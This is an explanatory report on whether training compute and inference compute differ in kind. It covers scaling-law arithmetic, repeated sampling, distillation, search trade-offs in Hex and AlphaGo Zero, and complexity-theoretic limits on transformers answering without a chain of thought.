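# Training compute and inference compute: whether they differ in kind, and whether inference could change pretraining

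## The two kinds of compute and how to tell whether they differ in kind

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The model's predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Researchers measure the computation used in both training and running a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the FLOP a developer uses to change the weights before release, and inference compute is the FLOP anyone uses to run the model to produce output.

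In the early 2020s, developers improved language models mainly by raising training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and inference compute became something to scale as well. Do the two kinds of compute play different roles in producing capabilities, or are they two ways of getting the same result? And if developers expect their models to use a lot of inference compute, should they change what they aim for in pretraining, what text they use and how they train?

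### From pretraining to use

Training starts with pretraining, which is usually the largest stage. The model works through trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text, but the text that follows a question isn't always an answer, so developers add post-training. The most relevant part of post-training here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates attempts at a task, some procedure scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers release the model after post-training.

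Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes the same pipeline and notes that a developer can use large amounts of inference either after release, to answer users, or before release, to produce training material. RL uses a lot of inference before release. The model runs inference to generate its attempts, but their purpose is to train it. This report counts these attempts as training compute and calls them "inference inside training".

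A model can use more inference compute on a single question in two basic ways. It can write a longer chain of thought (the reasoning tokens that come before an answer), or it can make many independent attempts, from which one is chosen (repeated sampling). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists search, which can combine the two by extending several lines of reasoning and dropping the weak ones.

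Generating a hundred separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each takes roughly as much compute as generating one chain of 100,000 tokens, but the two computations differ greatly in depth. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measures depth as the longest run of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Every generated token adds the depth of one pass through the network, so the long chain is about a hundred times deeper than the hundred attempts run in parallel. Its last token can build on everything before it, whereas each separate attempt starts without the others' work.

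### What each kind costs

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formulas for estimating compute. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

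These formulas leave out a term that grows with the length of the text, because the network compares each new token with the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues could safely ignore this term because most of their runs used contexts of 1,024 tokens, but ignoring it is less safe with long reasoning. In a model with an internal width of 8,192, their fuller formula makes this term as large as the main one at about 98,000 tokens, so a token that late in a chain of reasoning takes about twice the compute given by 2N.

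Ord's Forethought essay compares pretraining and inference compute for a model of roughly the GPT-4 class, with N = 10¹² parameters, D = 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Ignoring constant factors, pretraining takes 10²⁵ FLOP and each answer takes 10¹⁵, so inference overtakes pretraining at 10¹⁰ answers. With the constant factors of 6 for training and 2 for inference, pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵, and the crossover moves to 3 × 10¹⁰ (30 billion) answers. The number of parameters cancels out, so inference overtakes pretraining once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, that happens after 300 million answers.

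Popular services use as much compute for inference as for training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models of that period trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so a year of use took about as much compute as a training run.

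### What pretraining buys

Pretraining has a standard yardstick, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the true next token a probability of about 14% (a geometric average). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

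$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced errors in the published constants to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Using data recovered from one of the original plots, they got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

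Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with three hypothetical models, with losses calculated from the corrected constants.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
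| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.132 | 0.025 | 1.974 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter, does best of the three models with the same training budget. This is the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues got about 20 from their own fit, whereas the original constants would have implied about 70. The optimal ratio hardly depends on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it is proportional to training compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). With the corrected constants, this exponent is about −0.025, so ten times the compute lowers the ratio by about 6%.

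As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, though, the rule minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the compute needed to run the model. The last row of the table shows the effect of including that compute. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size can reach the same loss if the developer overtrains it, which here takes five times the training compute, and it then needs only a quarter of the compute to generate each token. The inference savings offset the extra training compute after about 24 trillion generated tokens, less than a year of traffic at the rate Altman gave.

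Those figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law on runs of up to roughly 500 billion tokens, far fewer than 29 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts loss less accurately the further one extrapolates it in compute.

### What repeated attempts buy

For repeated sampling the common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

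$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show programming problems on which their model Codex succeeded with probability 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Ten attempts raise the chance on the easier of these to 84%. On the harder one a hundred attempts give 39%. If p is exactly zero, no number of attempts helps. (In practice nobody knows p, and plugging a measured value into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 attempts per problem and calculated what share of all possible sets of k attempts contained at least one success.)

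On the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@k requires a verifier, something that tells a correct attempt from a wrong one, and these experiments used unit tests. Codex-S, a further-trained version, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests could pick from a hundred. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Generating a hundred attempts therefore improved the result by nearly 40 points when unit tests chose among them, but by only about 7 when the choice relied on the model's own probabilities.

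### Paying once for repeated work

Amortising means doing work once in training that the model would otherwise repeat at every use. The main method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to directly give the answers that it, or another model, reached with more computation.

Suppose that Ord's model of 10¹² parameters reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, which takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The developer has it answer 100,000 questions this way, then trains it to produce the same answers in 100 tokens without the reasoning. Generating the answers uses 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training on them adds only 6 × 10¹⁹. If the training works, each later question takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP less, so the compute saved exceeds the compute used after about 104,000 questions. Nearly all the compute used is inference done as part of training, so this break-even point is close to the number of worked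 answers, whatever the size of the model. Experiments are needed to find out whether the training works, and on which questions.

"Amortisation" also has related meanings. Hoffmann and colleagues use it in the ordinary accounting sense, for spreading the energy put into a model over its later use. Niu and colleagues use "training-time amortisation" to mean that developers save signals from a model's use and train on them later, offline. They distinguish this from improvements that a running system makes on the spot.

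### Four tests of a difference in kind

Training changes the weights and ordinary inference does not, so in one sense the two differ. It is an open question whether they also differ in what they can produce, and four tests provide evidence on it.

*Is there a steady exchange rate?* The exchange rate is how many times more inference compute gives the same improvement as a given multiple of training compute. If it held across tasks and budgets, a developer could treat the two as interchangeable. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several techniques and found no single rate. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more compute per inference could replace a factor of about 10 in training. Where answers are easy to check and attempts can run in parallel, they estimated that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute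 could replace a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training, but they had seen this only in coding and formal mathematics and were extrapolating well beyond their data. Most of the trade-offs also stopped working after one or two orders of magnitude. These findings predate reasoning models. Ord's later rule of thumb counts a tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

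If the two kinds of compute trade off at a steady rate, spending on them should stay within the same order of magnitude. In an example from Epoch AI, a laboratory spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, and a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other. The laboratory can then spend 10 units on each and get the same performance for 20 units instead of 101. If spending stayed very lopsided, the most likely reason would be that the known trade-offs had run out. However, almost any smooth trade-off looks steady over a short enough range, so a constant rate over one factor of ten is weak evidence that the two kinds are the same.

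The strongest test is whether one kind of compute has a ceiling that no amount of it can pass, because even a very poor exchange rate would let one kind substitute for the other. The arithmetic above suggests a possible ceiling for each kind. A problem on which p is zero stays unsolved however often the model tries. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters cannot reach Chinchilla's loss on any amount of text, because its size penalty alone is too large. But a ceiling may belong to a technique rather than to the kind of compute. Forethought's essay notes that many ways of scaling inference hit plateaus, and also that laboratories were quickly finding ways to use more compute before reaching a plateau. An observed plateau is a reason to suspect a difference in kind, but establishing one requires an argument, ideally a proof, that no better technique would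 raise the plateau.

*Is the compute spent once, or at every use?* By definition, training compute is spent once and inference compute at every use, but it can be hard to tell which of them a particular gain depends on. A model that scores higher after RL may have better weights, or it may just write longer answers, which take more compute each time. Ord has argued that for reasoning models the gain comes mostly from longer answers. Holding answer length fixed shows how much of the gain remains without them. Pretraining also affects the compute spent at every use. Ten times as much training compute, split in the Chinchilla-optimal way, means about three times as many parameters, so each generated token takes about three times as much compute for as long as people use the model. Inference compute has the advantage that a user can spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard proof and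 nothing extra on a simple request. Alone, this test shows only a difference in when compute is spent, but it becomes informative together with the next one.

*Can distillation turn a gain from inference into a gain from training?* If a model can learn to immediately answer questions that used to require long reasoning, including new ones, then the gain was convertible, and inference only provided it earlier. If the distilled model does well only on questions like those it trained on, or only when it can still write out the steps, then some of what inference contributes has to be computed when the model is used. In any given case, the gain will probably transfer only in part, so the useful measures are how much of the gap distillation closes and how much compute that takes.

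Training and inference compute are one resource used at different times if one can substitute for the other at a steady rate, neither hits a ceiling, and distillation can convert one into the other. If a ceiling remains after distillation, they differ in kind. The answer may well vary by task.

### Four degrees of change to pretraining

Whether heavy inference should change pretraining depends on what counts as a change. There are four degrees of it.

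1. Different proportions. The developer picks another balance of model size and data, and leaves everything else alone. Overtraining is the familiar example, and Train-to-Test scaling, which chooses the model size for questions that will get many attempts, is a newer one.
2. Different text. The model still learns to predict the next token, but in text chosen or written for the purpose, such as solutions that a reasoning model has worked out.
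3. A different objective. Training rewards something other than direct prediction of the next token, for instance reasoning that makes the next token easier to predict.
4. A different architecture. The network itself changes, so that it can compute for longer on each token or go on adjusting its weights during use.

To be relevant here, a change to pretraining must also depend on inference. Either it is worthwhile because people will run the model heavily, or it requires the developer to run models heavily during training. A faster training algorithm would improve pretraining without meeting either condition.

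New proportions are a change of quantity. Whether the other three changes are "qualitatively new" is partly a matter of definition, and new text is the hard case. With new text, the weights may absorb the results of reasoning that no human author ever wrote down, but the training program can stay the same line for line. From here on, "qualitatively new" refers only to a change of objective or architecture. This choice of terms doesn't imply anything about which change helps most, and a new kind of text could easily turn out to help more than a new objective.

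## Hex and AlphaGo Zero: search traded for training and trained back in

Researchers can cleanly measure how training and inference compute trade off in board games, because they can vary each one separately and count the games won. The inference compute goes into search. Before each move, the program tries possible continuations on an internal board and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each position added to the search is called a node and takes about one run of the network, so for a given network the number of nodes per move measures inference compute.

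### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself using search. To vary the training compute, he changed the number of layers, their width and the length of the training run. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9.

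Jones rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. He set perfect play at zero, with MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the reference. Random play on the 9×9 board is about 2,000 points lower. Between those extremes, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, whatever the size of the board.

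In all of those games the agents searched 64 nodes per move, as they had in training. Jones then had agents trained on the 9×9 board search anywhere from 1 to 512 nodes. The same network played much better with more search, and its rating followed an S-curve. For each level of strength, he then looked for the combinations of training and search that needed the least compute. Ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less compute per move, and this trade continued until the search was down to a single node.

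That rate relates multiples of two budgets of very different sizes, so it doesn't imply that a FLOP of training is worth about as much as a FLOP of search. Jones's largest runs on the 9×9 board used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while a network big enough for perfect play there needs only about 500,000 FLOP per node. Suppose that one agent trains with 10¹⁶ FLOP and searches 60 nodes per move, and another trains with 10¹⁷ FLOP and searches 4. At Jones's rate they are equally strong. The second agent uses 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more in training and saves about 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP on each move, so it uses less compute in total only after about 3 billion moves.

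Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training, and was surprised at first that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position that could arise.

### Where the trade-offs run out

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment for their Epoch AI survey. Jones had looked for the agent that used the least compute, whatever its size, so some of the reduction he found may have come from using smaller networks and training them for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson used only agents whose size and training grew together by a fixed recipe, which isolated the effect of search.

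The trade-off between training and search depended on how well the agents already played. Among weak agents, multiplying training compute by 10 improved play as much as multiplying search compute by about 40. Near perfect play, multiplying search compute by 13 improved play as much as multiplying training compute by 40. Scaling up the network alone could not take the agents past about −500 Elo, where the Elo formula predicts about one win in twenty games against a perfect player. Further improvement required more search. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

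The formula they fitted to these results makes it easier to see why the rate changes:

$$\text{Elo} = E + f(\log C) + g(\log M)$$

C is the training compute, M is the number of nodes per move, E is a constant, and f and g are S-curves. At any point, a tenfold increase in search has the same effect as g′/f′ tenfold increases in training, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g there. This ratio is steady only where both curves are roughly straight. Once f flattens out, more training adds almost nothing, so further gains have to come from search.

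The survey also covered techniques outside board games. For each, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far one kind of compute could replace the other before the exchange became worse than 6 to 1. The limits in the table therefore depend partly on that cut-off and don't always mean that performance stopped improving.

| Technique | Largest range in training compute | Largest range in inference compute | As models get larger |
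|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 16× | 5× | No change |
| Tree search (Hex) | 40× | 40× | Falls to nothing near perfect play |
| Pruning (removing weights after training) | About 10× | About 10× | Grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, every attempt checked | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, only a few attempts checked | 10× | 28× | No change |

The last two rows differ because a program that may submit only ten of its attempts must choose them with an imperfect filter, and past some point generating more attempts stops helping. Even the million-fold range for fully checked attempts may not hold up. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the gains levelled off despite full checking, and Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that gains on coding would level off too.

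They also considered combining techniques. In Hex, the combined range was nearly the sum of the range from adding search and the range from changing the size of the network. They thought this was a special case, since techniques that work in the same way tend to interfere with each other. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both save inference compute by making the model smaller. Where results are hard to check, they expected combinations to reach two or three orders of magnitude at most.

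### The 0.7 rule

These two studies are the basis for Ord's 0.7 rule, which his Forethought essay writes as a formula:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Ord concluded from them that increasing inference compute tenfold often helps as much as increasing pretraining compute by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude, and 0.7 is near the middle of that range. Jones's rate is 0.85. Epoch AI's Hex results range more widely, from about 0.6 for weak agents to about 1.45 for agents near perfect play.

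If each factor of ten in inference compute is worth 0.7 factors of ten in pretraining compute, then 10,000 times the usual inference compute is worth 2.8 factors of ten in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given that much inference should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The equivalent would be 10²⁶ FLOP if the rate were 0.5 and 10²⁸ if the rate were 1, so even within the range Ord started from, the answer is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

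The rule describes a slope that becomes wrong if extended too far. Jones's curves for individual agents already bend within a 512-fold range of search, whereas the rule, taken literally, implies that a model trained with only 10²⁰ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ if it had ten billion times the usual inference compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve with bends to results from one of his agents, in which only the search at play varied, and accurately predicted points outside the range used for the fit. The flattening in Hex is therefore regular enough to forecast, but measurements of only the steep middle part would not have revealed it.

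Applying the rule to language models also assumes that they behave like the systems in these studies. Ord thinks inference helps most on tasks with objectively verifiable answers and on tasks that take people a long time, so a single coefficient can't be right for all tasks. The rule is best used for rough estimates over one or two factors of ten, on tasks similar to those originally measured.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

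So far, search and training have been separate budgets. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used search to produce its training data. In Go, players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random weights and gave it no human games to learn from. Training repeated four steps.

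1. The network proposes moves and evaluates the position. From the board, it computes a probability for each possible move, p, and a value, v, which estimates who will win.

2. Search improves on the proposal. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Every simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position not yet in the search, which the network then evaluates. At each step along the way, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

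$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions found so far after that move, P(a) is the probability the network first gave it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and c is a constant. At first, the simulations mostly try moves to which the network gave high probabilities. As results accumulate, the simulations shift towards moves that have led to good positions. When the simulations end, the share that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p did.

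3. The program plays complete games against itself, using search for both sides, and the rules determine the winner, z. Each round of the loop produces 25,000 games.

4. Training moves the network's outputs towards the results of the search and the games. It minimises

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best previous one, it replaces that network in generating games, and the loop starts again.

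The longer of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Nearly all of its compute went to the inference that generated those games. If a game averaged 200 moves, the search simulations ran the network about 9 trillion times. The weight updates used 6.3 billion positions, each taking about three times as much compute as an ordinary run of the network, so together they took as much compute as about 19 billion runs. Generating the games therefore took roughly 500 times as much compute as training the network on them.

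Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) arrived at the same idea independently in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it expert iteration. A search (the expert) chooses moves, a network (the apprentice) learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. They tested it on 9×9 Hex with about 100,000 times less training compute than AlphaGo Zero. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had independently proposed a similar scheme for training safe AI systems, and in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he described AlphaGo Zero as an example of it. The search is amplification, his term for calling a model many times to get a better decision than it would make in one step, and the training step is distillation.

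### What the network absorbed

Silver and colleagues tested the finished program with and without search, in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move. With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without it, the program played the move the network gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055, which Ord puts at about the level of a human professional.

The network's rating of 3,055 without search is good evidence that the loop can convert inference compute into weights. The network started from random play and learned only from search results and the outcomes of games. Its rating was within 90 points of that of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. This comparison somewhat overstates the loop's contribution, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimated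 that two changes to the design each added around 600 points to the program's strength when it used search.

However, search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network without search would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. No one can measure a gap that large by direct play, so it has to be estimated from results against players in between. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals in the calculation because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo came out unrealistically high. The exact figure may be imprecise, but the gap is too large to be an artefact of the rating method.

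The 2,130 points do not measure the playing strength that only inference can provide, partly because the tournament gave the program more search than the network had trained to imitate. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so at the same speed the tournament's five seconds would allow about 20,000.

The loop also keeps the gap between the network and the search open. Christiano wrote that the network "chases this moving target", because each improvement to the network also improves the search that it guides. The two can only become equal if search stops finding better moves than the network proposes. In the Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, the gap closed and then reopened. They first trained a network to imitate a fixed search of 10,000 simulations that used no network. After 400,000 example moves, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162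 games. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search had given it a win rate of only 56%. Through distillation, the network had fully caught up with the first search, and it now had a much better search to match.

This also complicates the idea of an exchange rate. In Anthony and colleagues' experiment, training both replaced search and made each simulation more useful, so the benefits of the two kinds of compute could not simply be added together.

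A larger network might also have learned more. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how the strength of AlphaZero agents depends on network size in two smaller games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same scaling law held for Go, AlphaGo Zero could have used a network up to a hundred times larger and become stronger for the same training compute. According to the paper, the law may not carry over, since Go has a much bigger board and many more possible moves, and small networks have the advantage of running faster, which allows more search when time is limited. A developer who wanted the best player without search would probably have chosen a different network.

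In principle, enough of either kind of compute would give perfect play in these games. A 9×9 Hex board has at most 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸, arrangements of stones. A program could play perfectly by looking up the best move for each in a table, with no search, or by searching every possible continuation, with no training. The same is true of Go, with far larger numbers. AlphaGo Zero demonstrates a practical limit, since its network, trained the way it was, couldn't hold everything that search could work out in five seconds.

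How much search still helps after training also depends on the task. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plays video games as well as board games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested versions of MuZero that used search at different stages. Agents that searched only during training reached a median of 90% of the full agent's performance. In most environments, search after training added little, but in Go it was crucial. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, found that the gap between playing with and without search persisted throughout training, and suggested that planning helps most where play has to be precise.

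A likely reason is that Go often depends on long, exact sequences of moves. In a ladder, for instance, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. Human players learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Search can follow a ladder one move at a time, whereas a network without search has to predict the outcome in a single pass.

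### Why the loop suits board games

AlphaGo Zero simulated moves using the exact rules of Go. Every position it reached, however deep the search, could arise in a real game, so errors could come only from evaluating positions, not from mispredicting a move's effect. The rules are also unchanged when the board is rotated or reflected, which gave eight versions of every training position.

A program can search without being given the exact rules, but less reliably. MuZero learns its own model of how the game works and searches with that, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model became less accurate for ways of playing that differed from those in its training data. This is a serious weakness because the search is supposed to discover moves that the network wouldn't have chosen. When the researchers let the search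 explore without guidance from the network on Cart Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it did much worse with the learned model than with the true one. The gap didn't shrink quickly when they allowed more simulations.

Knowing for certain who won matters just as much. A game of Go between two random players still has a winner, so even the first round of AlphaGo Zero's training produced correct results to learn from. A reader commenting on Christiano's post noted that the network's predictions stay tied to reality because someone eventually wins. If the network had learned only from its own evaluations, nothing would have corrected an error that the search shared.

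Self-play supplied as many games as the computers could run, always against an opponent of similar strength. Because the opponent was a copy of the program, one network could also choose the moves for both sides inside the search.

Language tasks rarely offer all of these. A proof checker or a unit test can give a definite outcome, but there are no exact rules for which lines of reasoning are worth exploring, and for most questions no procedure can settle whether an answer is right. Ord considers running the same loop on language models (discussed in a later section), but thinks it might plateau quickly or require ever larger models to hold what each round of reasoning produces.

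## Composing permutations and recalling facts: a limit on each side

AlphaGo Zero's network could not match its own search, although in principle a large enough network could have. The argument that inference does something training cannot is stronger for language models. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then processes it. All positions can go through a layer at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one below. A transformer with 60 layers therefore does about 60 rounds of computation in sequence before it produces a token, however wide its layers are and however long it trained. It does another 60 when it reads that token back as input to produce the next one.

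### Five balls and a list of instructions

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in a row, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The instruction 23451 moves the second ball to first place, the third ball to second place and so on, and sends the first ball to the end.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| 23451 | BCDEA |
| 21345 | CBDEA |
| 23451 | BDEAC |
| 54321 | CAEDB |

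Each instruction is a permutation, and working out the combined effect of several is called composing them. The order matters. If the first two instructions had come in the opposite order, the row after them would have been ACDEB instead of CBDEA.

A model that writes down the row after every instruction can follow a list of 1,000 instructions in 1,000 easy steps, because each step needs only the previous row and the next instruction.

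A model that has to answer at once must do all of this inside its layers. Instead of going through the list one instruction at a time, it could compose adjacent instructions in pairs, all in parallel, then compose the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while a network's number of layers is fixed, so for any given network some lists are too long for this method.

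Some tasks have a shortcut. The order of a list of numbers doesn't affect the remainder when their sum is divided by seven, so a model can find the remainder by counting how often each number occurs, which attention does well. Composing permutations of four or fewer balls also breaks down into a fixed number of counting steps. Nobody knows how to do this with five balls, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible.

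### The theorems and their assumptions

Theorists prove limits of this kind by treating one pass through a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or the majority vote of their inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. AC⁰ is the smaller class of problems that circuits can solve under the same limits without majority gates. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

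These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer, and that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if each number has a constant number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰. Composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC⁰, so the limit is certain under that assumption. If precision may grow with the logarithm of the input length, the bound is TC⁰, and the limit depends on the conjecture, which most theorists believe but no one has proved, that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ problems may get deeper as the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into composing permutations of five objects, so if a TC⁰ circuit could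 compose them, the two classes would be equal.

Li and colleagues also proved that if a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it with a chain of thought of about T tokens. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. Attention fetches the next gate's two inputs from the text so far, and the feed-forward network combines them. The circuit can have any depth, because each value the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, but not that training will find them.

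How much a chain of thought adds depends on how fast its length grows with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that a chain of logarithmic length adds little and one of linear length adds considerably more. It also showed that transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts.

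| Chain length for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems with constant-depth circuits |
| Proportional to log n | Little more than that |
| Proportional to n | Also composing permutations, and anything else that a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading of the input |
| Polynomial in n | Everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time |
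| Unlimited | Everything any computer can do |

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a serial problem. A problem is inherently serial only if circuits of polynomial size can't solve it even when their depth may grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length. By that standard the five balls are a parallel problem, since composing in pairs takes only a logarithmic number of rounds. One of the paper's examples of a serial problem is Rule 110, a row of cells that each switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Eight simple rules govern it, yet it can imitate any computer, and there is no known way to find a cell's state after many updates without going through them in sequence.

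The existence of such problems is also unproved, though widely assumed. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that mathematical question answering is one of them. This is less secure, as they partly acknowledge, because their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem. A parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer.

### Experiments with permutations

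Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers from scratch, some to give only the final answer and others to write out the full chain of intermediate results first. A chain also gives the model more to learn from, which could by itself explain an improvement, so they trained a third group to predict the intermediate result at each position of the input without ever reading these predictions back. On permutations of five objects, the models without a chain mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Only the models that wrote a chain learned the task well. Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by seven has a shortcut, and even networks with few layers did this well without a chain on lists of moderate length.

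The theorems of Li and colleagues rule out a network that gets every input right, but not one that gets 99% of them right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore studied average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. For the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling falls to 1 in 60 as lists get longer, so one pass eventually does no better than guessing. (At logarithmic precision, this too depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.)

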